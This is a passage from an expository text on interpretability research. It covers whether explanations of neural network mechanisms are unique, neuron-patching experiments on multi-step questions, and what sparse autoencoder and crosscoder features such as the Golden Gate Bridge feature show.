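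Mamba is a harder test of generality because it has neither attention heads nor the separate MLP blocks of a transformer. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) looks for the states that matter for recall and then applies ROME to several of Mamba's matrices. ROME can be applied to them because any matrix that multiplies a vector can be treated as a memory of keys and values, so a successful edit would not show that Mamba and GPT-2 XL share a mechanism. Both models might still gather associations at the end of the subject's name and select among them once the relation is known. An interchange intervention could test this by replacing only the subject information in Mamba's state with another subject's, which should change the answer from "Seattle" to that subject's city.

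## Counting the alternatives in Boolean networks and groups of twelve neurons

ROME edits at many different layers can make a language model output that the Space Needle is in Paris, so a successful edit at one layer does not single out that layer. Similarly, a network that does modular addition with the Pizza algorithm would probably pass some tests for the Clock algorithm. In very small networks, researchers can list every explanation that passes a given test and count them.

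In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data and the model's assumptions allow only one set of values for its parameters. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) call a method of explaining neural networks identifiable if only one explanation of a given behaviour meets the method's criteria. They tested two common methods on networks that compute simple logic functions, and neither was identifiable.

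### Two ways to search

An explanation here consists of an algorithm and the place in the network where it runs. In a circuit-first search, the researcher looks for a subset of neurons and connections that reproduces the network's behaviour by itself, then works out what each neuron in the subset computes. The study of indirect objects in GPT-2 small roughly followed this approach. In an algorithm-first search, the researcher proposes an algorithm, looks for neurons whose activations correspond to its variables, and tests the correspondence with interchange interventions.

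Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they explain the same behaviour by the same method but propose different algorithms, or put the same algorithm in different places. This definition excludes harmless differences, such as those between a detailed and a coarse description that serve different purposes.

### An XOR network that fits two algorithms

XOR, or "exclusive or", takes two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. One algorithm for XOR checks whether both inputs are 0 and whether both are 1, and outputs 1 if neither is true. Another checks whether only a is 1 and whether only b is 1, and outputs 1 if either is true.

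It is possible to build a network by hand that fits both. The first layer has three neurons:

n = ReLU(1 − a − b)
t = ReLU(a + b − 1)
c = ReLU(a)

The second layer has two:

u = ReLU(c − n − t)
v = ReLU(1 − c − n − t)

The network adds u and v and answers 1 if the total is above 0.5.

| a, b | n | t | c | u | v | u + v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
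| 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To test the "neither or both" algorithm, we can match "neither" with n and "both" with t. With (1, 0) as the base input and (1, 1) as the source, copying t from the source changes it from 0 to 1, so u becomes ReLU(1 − 0 − 1) = 0 and v stays at 0. The network then outputs 0, as the algorithm predicts when "both" becomes true.

To test the "only a or only b" algorithm, we can match its two checks with u and v. If the base is (0, 0) and the source is (1, 0), copying u changes the answer from 0 to 1, again as predicted. All the other swaps also give the predicted answers, so each algorithm has an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%.

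These are different algorithms for the same behaviour, so they count as incompatible under the definition. But a longer algorithm contains both. The network first checks for "neither" and "both", then combines the results with its copy of a to determine which input alone is 1, and then produces its output. A researcher who tested only n and t would describe one stage correctly and could easily mistake it for the whole computation.

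Interpreting a single neuron can also be ambiguous. A neuron that computes ReLU(a + b) outputs 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four Boolean inputs. It detects "at least one" if we set the threshold between 0 and 1, and "both" if we set it between 1 and 2. The activations fit both readings, so we would have to look at how later neurons use the value before choosing one.

### How many explanations pass

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, then ran every possible subset of it as a separate network. They found 85 subsets that computed XOR without error. These subsets had an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total, in which every neuron's activations matched some logic gate. They did not count interpretations that differ only by swapping the labels 0 and 1.

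The algorithm-first search covered only two algorithms on the same network. It found 159 placements with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, including some for each algorithm. There are 56 algorithms for XOR within the depth considered, so a full search might have found more.

The 159 placements are more troubling than the 45,543 interpretations, because the interpretations only had to match the activations, while the placements had to predict the results of interventions. The count of 85 circuits depends on a lenient criterion. If a network has two separate groups of neurons that each compute XOR, either group counts as a perfect circuit by itself, but only a circuit containing both would pass the completeness test that Wang and colleagues used for indirect object identification. A stricter criterion should shorten the list, though probably not to one.

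The researchers repeated the experiment with other logic gates and with two to five neurons in each hidden layer. As the networks grew, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700, excluding networks for which the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation, even though the search skipped any circuit that kept 70% or more of the network.

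Training one network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. This suggests that spare capacity is part of the reason multiple explanations exist. The implications for language models are unclear, because they have far more neurons than these networks but also perform far more tasks.

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last layers, with three neurons each, contained 3,209 valid circuits. The ambiguity therefore occurs with realistic images too, but they searched a part of the network about as small as the XOR network. They acknowledge that large language models might differ, and argue that anyone who thinks they do should explain why the problem would disappear.

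### Maps that can match any algorithm

An algorithm-first search needs a rule for translating activations into the algorithm's variables. In the XOR example, every variable had its own neuron. Other studies allow linear maps, which can rotate the activations so that a variable corresponds to a direction. But the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear, so *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens if the map can be any reversible function.

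With such a map, an interchange intervention has four steps. The researcher maps the activations from the base and source runs into new coordinates, swaps the coordinates that stand for one variable, maps the result back into ordinary activations, and lets the network finish. Sutter and colleagues prove that some map will make every swap come out as the algorithm predicts, for any algorithm that gives the right outputs, if the following conditions hold:

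- The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts and digital images can.
- No layer loses information, so two different inputs never produce the same activations.
- At every layer, each possible output has at least one activation vector that leads to it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each of the algorithm's variables its own coordinates.
- The network solves the task.

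The map can do this because no two inputs share an activation vector. If it is complicated enough, it can identify which inputs produced the activations in a swap and map the result back to an activation vector that makes the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. Because the map itself can supply the predicted answers, passing the test is little evidence of how the network computes.

In the network that adds three numbers, a source input of 4, 5, 10 was supposed to separate the proposal that a group of neurons holds a + b, which predicts 12, from the proposal that it holds b + c, which predicts 16. But if the layer retains all three numbers and the other conditions hold, one map will produce 12 and another will produce 16, so this input no longer separates the two proposals.

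The proof shows only that such maps exist, so Sutter and colleagues also tested whether training can find them. They started with Geiger and colleagues' task of comparing two pairs of shapes, but used vectors instead of shapes. With linear maps, the algorithm that compares each pair fitted the first layers of a small trained network well and the third much less well. With a non-linear map, it fitted all the layers almost perfectly, so the fit no longer showed where the comparisons happen. The same kind of map reached over 80% accuracy on a network with random weights.

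Training did not always find a map. For an algorithm that stores the first item and then computes the answer, accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map Sutter and colleagues used. They think their non-linear map was too small for this case.

They then tested indirect object identification, using a short algorithm that first finds which of the two names the sentence repeats. The Pythia models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task, but those with 31 and 70 million did not. Yet a non-linear map matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size tested. This goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. An untrained model has no mechanism for choosing the right name, so the mechanism must have come from the map.

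The dilemma in the title is that a narrow class of maps may miss concepts that a network uses, while a broad class will match almost anything. The simplest response is to allow only linear maps, as Palumbo and colleagues did when they tested the account of modular addition. Linear maps gave more sensible results here too. In the 410-million-parameter model, their score rose through training roughly as the model learned the task, while the most complex map scored almost perfectly from the start.

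Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to think the network stores the concept linearly. They are wary of treating this as a general solution, because other researchers have found concepts that networks seem to store non-linearly. A researcher who assumes linear storage also cannot use the result as evidence for it. They say linear storage looks plausible because the linear score follows training, but admit they cannot justify this intuition formally. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may have added something to the computation.

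Testing on new material may be a better safeguard because it doesn't assume any particular form of storage. Sutter and colleagues also trained the non-linear map on prompts with one set of names, and its accuracy was low on prompts with another set. The map had apparently learned what to do with particular names rather than how the model tells a repeated name from an unrepeated one. It had generalised to new prompts with familiar names, so an ordinary train-test split would not have exposed the problem. Testing on new names and using an untrained model as a control, as careful studies do for probes, would make a high score much harder to explain away.

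### The Lion King demonstration

Researchers cannot count every explanation in a large language model, but they can examine every part of a small proposed group of neurons. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, does this in response to a demonstration by Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally. Goodfire's researchers gave Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba, a riddle about *The Lion King* whose answer is Scar, the villain. They removed 18 neurons picked from an attribution graph, a diagram of how strongly each part of a model influenced an answer. The model then answered "Simba", the hero, and its probability for "Scar" was 0.24. When they removed 18 random neurons from the same layers instead, that probability stayed at 0.91.

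The demonstration is one example in a much broader argument that Cammarata makes in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay presented as a working hypothesis. Cammarata, who co-wrote the studies of curve detectors, argues that neurons and their circuits are already legible, so researchers can study them directly without first training a second model to untangle them. In this view, most neurons that seem to have unrelated meanings have one main meaning with related offshoots. For instance, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of units have one main job.

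The essay also reinterprets the neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues had looked for a property that these share and concluded that there wasn't one. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects V shapes, because it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes suppress it. This is a small case of the identifiability problem, because "cats and cars" and "V shapes" can both fit the neuron's strongest activations, though only the second predicts its responses to flames.

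Neel Nanda, first author of the modular addition study, objected that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, as IBTimes UK also reports. He is concerned that explaining some of what a neuron does will not guarantee a complete picture (Hindustan Times, *AI models may not be so opaque after all*). A rise from the 1.7% of neurons that Cammarata could interpret in GPT-2 XL in 2023 to 90% would be remarkable, but thezvi notes in *I Can See Everything* that the two figures are not directly comparable. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, reports that neurons are sparse, concisely describable and predictable. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also supports using neurons, which it finds are as sparse a set of units as learned features.

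The case for neurons does not depend on the Lion King example, and Yavuz does not dispute it. Yavuz asks the narrower question of how much of such a group a model needs before its answer changes, and whether different neurons could do the same. The study is a single-author preprint from November 2026 and has not been formally peer reviewed. Yavuz used models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters and at most 11 questions per model in the main experiment, and did not test Goodfire's 18 neurons because Qwen3-32B was too large for the available hardware.

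A group of 12 neurons has 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all. Yavuz did this with a new group of neurons for each question. He et al. also tested every subset in groups of 14 attention heads, but they used over two thousand pairs of prompts for one task.

### Twelve neurons without a city

The first experiment used ten questions about capital cities, each with two options labelled A and B, such as Paris and Stockholm. In Qwen3-0.6B, Yavuz measured the margin, which is the logit of the correct letter minus the logit of the other letter. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons that had a large effect when set to zero. Yavuz intervened only at the last token of the prompt.

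Zeroing the 12 neurons lowered the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The 12 neurons' effects added up almost exactly, and the subsets with large effects on one wording of a question also had large effects on other wordings. On ten new questions, zeroing the neurons lowered the margin by 24%. A researcher could easily have concluded that the neurons represent the capital, or the fact that Paris is the capital of France.

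Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions, and the margin hardly changed, whether or not the other question had the same correct letter. The activations were nearly constant. They had a typical size of 2.53 and typically differed from their average on the other questions by 0.12.

To see why zeroing and replacement give different results, suppose a neuron has an activation of 2.5 on every question and adds 1 to the margin. Setting its activation to zero lowers the margin by 1 whether the question is about France or Sweden. Replacing its activation on the question about France with its activation on the one about Sweden leaves the margin unchanged, because both activations are 2.5.

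This removes the evidence for a city concept. Harding's first criterion requires the activations to carry information about the city, and a constant carries none. The real activations vary slightly, but exchanging that variation too in the replacement test had no effect, so the model does not seem to use it. The neurons clearly matter to the answer, but they may supply something that every question in this format needs. Removing them would then harm all the answers without removing anything about Paris.

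The model could still get the right city from other neurons, or from earlier tokens, which the experiment did not alter. Choosing neurons by the effect of zeroing them also favours neurons that are always strongly active. Random neurons are a useful control for whether a group matters more than most, but researchers have to compare the group's activations across cities to find out whether it encodes a particular city.

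### From Scar to Simba

The second experiment used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" A model can answer this by first identifying the main character as Simba and then identifying his father's killer as Scar. Yavuz wrote 20 such questions and tested Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. The models got almost all the separate facts right but answered only 11 or 12 of the 20 two-step questions correctly as first worded. They usually erred by giving the intermediate answer, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of the country where *Hamlet* is set.

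For each question that a model answered with a clear enough margin, Yavuz ran the model on only the first step, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", and saved its activations. Yavuz then copied the activations of 12 selected neurons into the run on the full question. In the Lion King example, the margin is the logit of "Scar" minus the logit of "Simba". An effect of 1 in the table means the patch reduced the margin to zero, and an effect above 1 means "Simba" then had the higher logit.

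| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Patching all 12 neurons makes the model prefer the intermediate answer | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| The model's written answer then begins with it | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Patching 12 random neurons makes the model prefer it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fewest neurons needed for the Lion King question | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Fewest neurons needed, range over questions | 1–6 | 1–8 | 1–7 |
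| Questions with sufficient subsets that share no neuron | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |
| Median effect on the question the neurons were selected for | 1.52 | 1.89 | 1.82 |
| Median effect of the same neurons on other questions | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

The shift that Goodfire showed in a 32-billion-parameter model thus also occurs in three much smaller ones, though with patching instead of removal. Some shifts are partial. For example, when Qwen3-1.7B was asked for the country containing the city where the Beatles formed, patching changed its answer from "England" to "Liverpool, England", which counts as beginning with the intermediate answer.

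Unlike the neurons in the capital-city experiment, these respond to the content of the question, but they may not specifically represent "Simba". When Yavuz copied in activations from an unrelated two-step question, the margin still fell by 85% to 92% at the median. Most of the lead for "Scar" can therefore disappear without any information about Simba, and the matching activations are needed mainly to push the model past that point. Copying in the matching activations also raised the logit of the intermediate answer, so it does more than disrupt the correct answer.

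The neurons worked almost as well when Yavuz reworded a question, but had little effect on other questions. So they are poor candidates for a general mechanism that holds the result of the first step, whatever that result is. Either the model has no such mechanism at the last token, or it uses different neurons for Simba, France and Beethoven. Selecting the neurons separately for each question would also favour neurons tied to that question, even if more general ones exist.

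Arithmetic may largely explain why some subsets share no neuron, although such subsets look like the best evidence of duplicate mechanisms. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.5. If the model prefers "Scar" by 2.2, any five neurons are enough to change its answer, and two sets of five can have no neuron in common. If it prefers "Scar" by 3.2, the change takes seven neurons, and any two sets of seven must share at least two. The neurons have the same effect in both cases, and only the model's initial confidence differs.

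The results follow this pattern. Excluding questions on which the full group failed, separate sufficient subsets existed for 13 of the 15 questions with a margin below 4 and for only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after looking at some of the data and calls this analysis exploratory. The real effects were also close to additive, although the combined effect of several neurons was typically somewhat smaller than the sum of their separate effects.

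Yavuz found these separate subsets by calculating margins and did not check the model's output when each was patched. For the Lion King question in Qwen3-1.7B, Yavuz did check four subsets of four neurons. Each made the model output "Simba", and all four shared the same two neurons. The smallest subsets are the smallest only within the chosen 12 neurons, and a different choice of candidates could produce smaller ones.

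### Whether alternatives defeat an identification

Whether these counts rule out identifying a concept with a mechanism depends on why there are several explanations.

Sometimes the alternatives are all parts of one mechanism. A person can live with one kidney, so neither kidney is necessary, but the kidneys are still where the body filters blood. Similarly, if two groups of neurons both supply "Simba" and either is enough, an accurate claim has to include both groups and the fact that either is enough. Wang and colleagues treated redundancy this way when they included the backup name movers in their circuit for indirect objects. A researcher can test for redundancy by disabling each group separately and then both together. Redundancy does rule out the claim that one of the groups is the mechanism by itself, so a token identity claim would have to cover the whole collection.

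Yavuz's separate subsets show that copying different sets of activations can push a model from "Scar" to "Simba". They do not yet show redundancy of this kind, because neurons in different subsets may do different jobs when the model answers normally. For example, one set could mainly weaken "Scar" while another strengthens "Simba". Yavuz similarly concludes that such a demonstration proves that a sufficient intervention exists but does not describe the necessary mechanism.

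In other cases, the test is too weak. If an unrestricted map can match an algorithm to an untrained network, two algorithms that pass with such maps are not serious rivals, because passing is not evidence for either. The identification is unsupported until someone applies a stricter test.

Méloux and colleagues doubt that a preference for simple explanations would settle the remaining cases, because one extra neuron seems a poor reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation. They think it is more promising to require an explanation to account for every part of the network, including the parts it leaves out. In the hand-built XOR network, the "neither or both" algorithm passes because the test ignores u and v. If its supporter also had to explain why changing u changes the answer, they would have to add another stage, which would turn it into the longer algorithm that contains both proposals.

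Some rival explanations might survive even that. Méloux and colleagues compare them to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which make identical predictions in different terms. They also describe a pragmatic view that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it predicts and controls a network well enough. Williams and colleagues could accept this more easily than Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who argue that each network has a single ideal explanation. But the counts of XOR explanations don't show that any two of them would survive every test, because the circuit interpretations only had to match the network's activations and the placements only had to predict the effects of interventions on their own variables.

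The problem also occurs in large language models. Yavuz cites work by Chen and colleagues, who found structurally different circuits for the same task, including a very small one in which no single connection was indispensable. For the Lion King question, a useful next experiment would be to take two subsets that can each produce "Simba" and disable them during an ordinary run, separately and then together, by replacing their activations with ones from unrelated questions instead of zeros. If the model still answered "Scar" with either subset disabled but failed with both disabled, they would be copies of a working part. If disabling both made no difference, neither would be necessary for the answer, even though each can change it.

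## The Golden Gate Bridge feature and other learned features

Yavuz started from neurons, which the architecture defines. Another approach is to train a second network to find units for describing the first. In May 2024, Anthropic researchers did this for Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's medium-sized commercial model, and found a unit that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Some of what this method finds may depend on the second network's size and random seed rather than on Claude.

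### Three concepts in two dimensions

Researchers look beyond single neurons mainly because of superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to represent three concepts. It can give each concept a direction of length 1, with 120 degrees between any two:

- bridges: (1, 0)
- music: (−0.5, 0.87)
- law: (−0.5, −0.87)

A text only about bridges produces the activation (1, 0). Its projections onto the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU replaces the negative values with zero, leaving only the value for bridges for the next layer to use. No single neuron represents law, because the first neuron has the same value for law as for music.

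The scheme works less well when concepts occur together. A text about bridges and music produces (0.5, 0.87), whose projection onto each of the two directions is 0.5, half of what it should be. If all three concepts are present, the directions cancel and the activation is (0, 0). Superposition therefore works best for concepts that rarely appear together, like the cars and dogs in InceptionV1. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks learn such arrangements. The nearly perpendicular directions available in larger layers interfere with each other much less than these three do.

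### Rewriting an activation as a few active features

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such directions without being told what the concepts are. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to Claude 3 Sonnet, an encoder turns the activation x into a long list of feature activations fᵢ, and a decoder uses that list to rebuild x:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ·x + cᵢ)
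x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x)dᵢ

The vector dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and the full set of directions is the dictionary. Training sets eᵢ, cᵢ, dᵢ and b to minimise the average, over many tokens, of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises active features, and λ sets how heavily. In the example above, the three directions add up to zero, so (1, 0) equals both "1 × bridges" and "1.5 × bridges + 0.5 × music + 0.5 × law". Both reconstructions are perfect, but the penalty is λ for the first and 2.5λ for the second, so training favours the first.

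The same penalty can lead the autoencoder to learn features that the network does not represent separately. For the text about bridges and music, the penalty is 2λ when two features are used. If the dictionary has room for a fourth direction, (0.5, 0.87), one feature can reconstruct the activation with a penalty of λ. If songs about bridges are common enough in the data, the autoencoder may add a feature for them, even though the network in this example has directions only for bridges, music and law.

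### A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge

Templeton's team trained autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. They chose that layer partly because they expected it to contain abstract features. They trained three dictionaries:

| Features in the dictionary | Share that never fired on 10 million tokens | Features for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | 1 |
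| 4,194,304 | about 35% | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | 11 |

In each dictionary, fewer than 300 features were active per token on average. The reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the layer's activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

The Golden Gate Bridge feature comes from the largest dictionary. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes it as a specific combination of neurons that becomes active when the model encounters a mention or picture of the bridge. To measure its specificity (whether the bridge is present when the feature is active), the researchers sampled about 1,000 of its activations. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, rated each one from 0 (the bridge was irrelevant to the whole text) to 3 (the highlighted words clearly referred to it). The strongest activations were almost all references to the bridge. Weaker ones included references to other San Francisco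 landmarks, similar bridges and monuments elsewhere.

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post, objects to the name "Golden Gate Bridge feature" on the grounds that most of the feature's activations have nothing to do with the bridge, so naming it after its strongest examples gives a false sense of security. A commenter on the post adds that a feature combining the bridge with positive sentiment could look like a pure bridge feature at high activations and behave quite differently at low ones. Templeton and colleagues had already noted in their paper that weak activations are less specific, and had argued that the largest activations have the most effect on the model. They also found that rounding small activations to zero can improve specificity without making the reconstruction much worse. These points reasonably defend the label for strong activations, but it then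 describes only part of what the feature does.

It is harder to measure whether the feature responds whenever the bridge is mentioned. As a basic check, the researchers tested it on the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, including Japanese, Russian and Greek. In every case, it had the highest average activation of any feature in the dictionary. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text. The feature is therefore unlikely to detect only the English words "Golden Gate".

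### What clamping and ablation add

The scores and translations support the weakest claim about representation, that the concept can be read from the activations. The researchers tested whether the feature influences behaviour by clamping it, which means holding it at a chosen value while the model runs. When they clamped it at ten times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

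This result could have contradicted their interpretation, because they had inferred the feature's meaning from texts in which it was active and then changed it in conversations where it was not. But like any steering experiment, it shows only that the direction can control the output, and here the feature was set to ten times its maximum, a level it never reaches on its own. To show that Claude uses the feature, one could set it to zero while the model answers ordinary questions about the bridge, then check whether those answers get worse while answers about other bridges do not.

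Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers do set features to zero. They gave the model the text "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels" and measured how much each active feature contributed to the model predicting "sad" rather than "happy". The two features with the largest effects were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness. This is evidence that the model uses these features under normal conditions, although only for a single sentence.

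The best-identified feature in the paper may be one for errors in code, because the researchers tested rival descriptions of it and found that interventions in opposite directions had opposite effects. It fired on the misspelled variable name "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme but not on the same misspelling in English prose, so it isn't a general typo detector. It also fired on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions, so it isn't limited to typos in code either. When the researchers clamped it to a high value, the model output a false error message for correct code, and when they clamped it to a strongly negative value, the model gave the output that faulty code would have produced without the bug.

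None of this shows that a concept is located specifically in the middle layer. Templeton's team looked for features only there, so they could not have found out whether the same concept is just as easy to read or control elsewhere.

### Does the feature belong to Claude or to the dictionary?

The smallest dictionary has one feature for San Francisco, the next has two and the largest has eleven. The eleven have similar directions and cover more specific topics. This pattern, called feature splitting, makes it hard to say which feature is Claude's concept of San Francisco. The smallest dictionary also has a feature for popular tourist attractions that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, the Eiffel Tower and the Sistine Chapel.

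A concept is more likely to have its own feature if it is common in the data. Templeton and colleagues found that a city, animal, food or chemical element was more than 50% likely to have a feature once its frequency reached roughly 1 divided by the number of features in the dictionary that ever fire. By this estimate, a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion such features. A model may therefore have a concept even if the dictionary has no feature for it. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. A network can also represent New York City without a dedicated feature, by combining a feature for large cities that aren't capitals with one for places in New York state.

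Leask and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, argue that larger dictionaries don't converge on a list of basic units. They trained another autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary, and it split many of them into simpler parts. For instance, a feature for Einstein broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". We would expect this if the sparsity penalty favors features that represent common combinations, as with the songs about bridges. Larger dictionaries also contained some information that smaller ones lacked, so they do more than rearrange the same content.

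Autoencoders that differ only in their random seed also learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features each on one MLP block of Llama 3 8B and found that only about 30% of the features were shared between seeds. Defenders can reply that the other 70% may still be real. Suppose a layer has 1,000 real features and each autoencoder finds a random 300 of them. Any two autoencoders will then share about 90, or 30% of each one's features, even though every feature in both is real. If this explanation is right, the overlap should rise as dictionaries get large enough to find most of the features, and a failure to rise would be evidence against it.

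Paulo and Belrose also found that autoencoders with a ReLU and the penalty described above were more stable than a newer type that keeps a fixed number of features active. Anthropic used the ReLU type on Claude 3 Sonnet, but the stability of the Golden Gate Bridge feature itself remains unsettled. Retraining the largest dictionary with another seed would test it directly. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide up the activations rather than as a complete list of the features the model uses.

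Another problem is that an interpretable feature is not by itself evidence of something the model has learned. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights, and an automated scoring procedure rated the resulting features about as interpretable as those from trained transformers. Similarly, Sutter and colleagues found that a flexible map can match an algorithm to an untrained network.

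Text has structure before any network processes it, and a random transformer still passes on which tokens it received, so a feature that fires on the word "bridge" could come from the input alone. It is much harder to see how a random network could produce a feature that fires on division by zero and on a misspelled variable but not on the same misspelling in prose. A random network also could not produce the steering results, because clamping one of its features would not make it produce coherent text about anything. A high interpretability score is therefore weak evidence that a feature was learned unless a random network scores clearly lower. The more abstract features and the steering results are better evidence.

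Adding the Golden Gate Bridge direction to Claude 3 Sonnet's activations has the same effect no matter how researchers found the direction. But the dictionary does affect which of many similar directions they pick, and where they draw the line between the bridge and its surroundings. So it seems fair to say that the model has a direction that tracks and can promote the Golden Gate Bridge. It is much less certain that this feature is one of the units the model computes with.

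### Circuits built from neurons

Templeton and colleagues had evidence that learned features work better than neurons, which is a reason to deal with these problems rather than use neurons instead. For 82% of a random sample of features, no neuron in the preceding layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. They also found 100 random features considerably easier to interpret than 100 random neurons.

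Arora and colleagues compare neurons with learned features by counting how many of each are needed to explain a behaviour. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on subject–verb agreement, using sentence openings such as "The secretaries near the cars", which should continue with "have" and not "has". They ranked the units by estimated importance, kept the top ones, and replaced the rest with their average activations. About 200 MLP neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, and removing those neurons eliminated almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb. Circuits made of learned features from the MLP blocks were no smaller.

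Earlier studies had found neurons much worse, and Arora and colleagues give two reasons. First, those studies measured the output vector of each MLP block rather than its neurons. An MLP block applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which gives individual neurons a special status. It then mixes their activations into an output vector for the residual stream, and nothing in the architecture makes the individual coordinates of that vector meaningful. Measuring the neurons before the mixing made circuits about 100 times smaller. The second reason was the method used to estimate each neuron's importance, and switching to a better one closed the rest of the gap.

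They also traced how a related version of the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The automated search returned 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 of these by hand because their descriptions were particularly meaningful, and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. Changing the activations of any group except the one for "state" changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name the capital of a different state. This is evidence that the model takes an intermediate step through Texas. However, the 234 neurons the researchers left out had passed the same threshold for importance.

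The two studies measure different things, so their results are compatible. A feature for Texas might be a combination of 30 neurons, none of which correlates strongly with it or is easy to interpret by itself. Templeton's comparison would then favour the feature, while a circuit of neurons could still be small. Neurons also have practical advantages, since they don't change with an autoencoder's seed or size and together they account for the block's whole output. But Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they suggest grouping them. Choosing the groups gives researchers back some of the freedom that using neurons had removed.

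The comparison also depends on the models and dictionaries. The researchers used one public set of autoencoders for Llama, and a better-trained set might give smaller circuits. They suggest newer MLP designs may make neurons sparser than in older models.

### One feature across many layers

An autoencoder trained on the middle layer can't show whether the same feature exists in other layers. The residual stream carries information forward, so separate autoencoders for layers 15 and 16 would probably find many of the same features. Several layers may also each write part of a single feature. Templeton and colleagues call this cross-layer superposition and suspect that it is common in large models, because little in training pushes a feature to stay within one layer.

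Crosscoders, which Anthropic researchers introduced later in 2024, deal with both problems by learning one set of features for several layers at once. If aˡ is the activation at layer l, then

fᵢ = ReLU(Σₗ eᵢˡ·aˡ + cᵢ)
âˡ = bˡ + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢˡ

Each feature has a single strength fᵢ for a given token, but a separate direction dᵢˡ in every layer. Training minimises

Σₗ ‖aˡ − âˡ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ Σₗ ‖dᵢˡ‖

The length of dᵢˡ shows how strongly the feature is present at layer l. If a bridge feature had lengths of 0, 0.8, 1 and 0.9 in four successive layers, it would appear at the second layer and remain through the fourth. Saying only that the feature is in layer 3 would be true but misleading, like saying that BERT represents nouns in its sixth layer when the information is in layers 4 to 9. The lengths do not show which head or MLP block wrote the feature or which later components use it, so a researcher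 would still need to intervene on those components to find out.

The same equations work for two models if l stands for a model instead of a layer. Researchers can then look for features that only one model has, for example after fine-tuning. But the penalty can make a shared feature look exclusive to one model. If fᵢ is 1 on a token and the concept adds a vector of length t to a model's activation, the best length r for the crosscoder's direction minimises (t − r)² + λr. This gives r = t − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.5, a concept that adds a vector of length 1 in the first model and 0.2 in the second gets lengths of 0.75 and 0. The feature seems to be missing from the second model, although the concept is present there more weakly.

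### Features that match after a rotation

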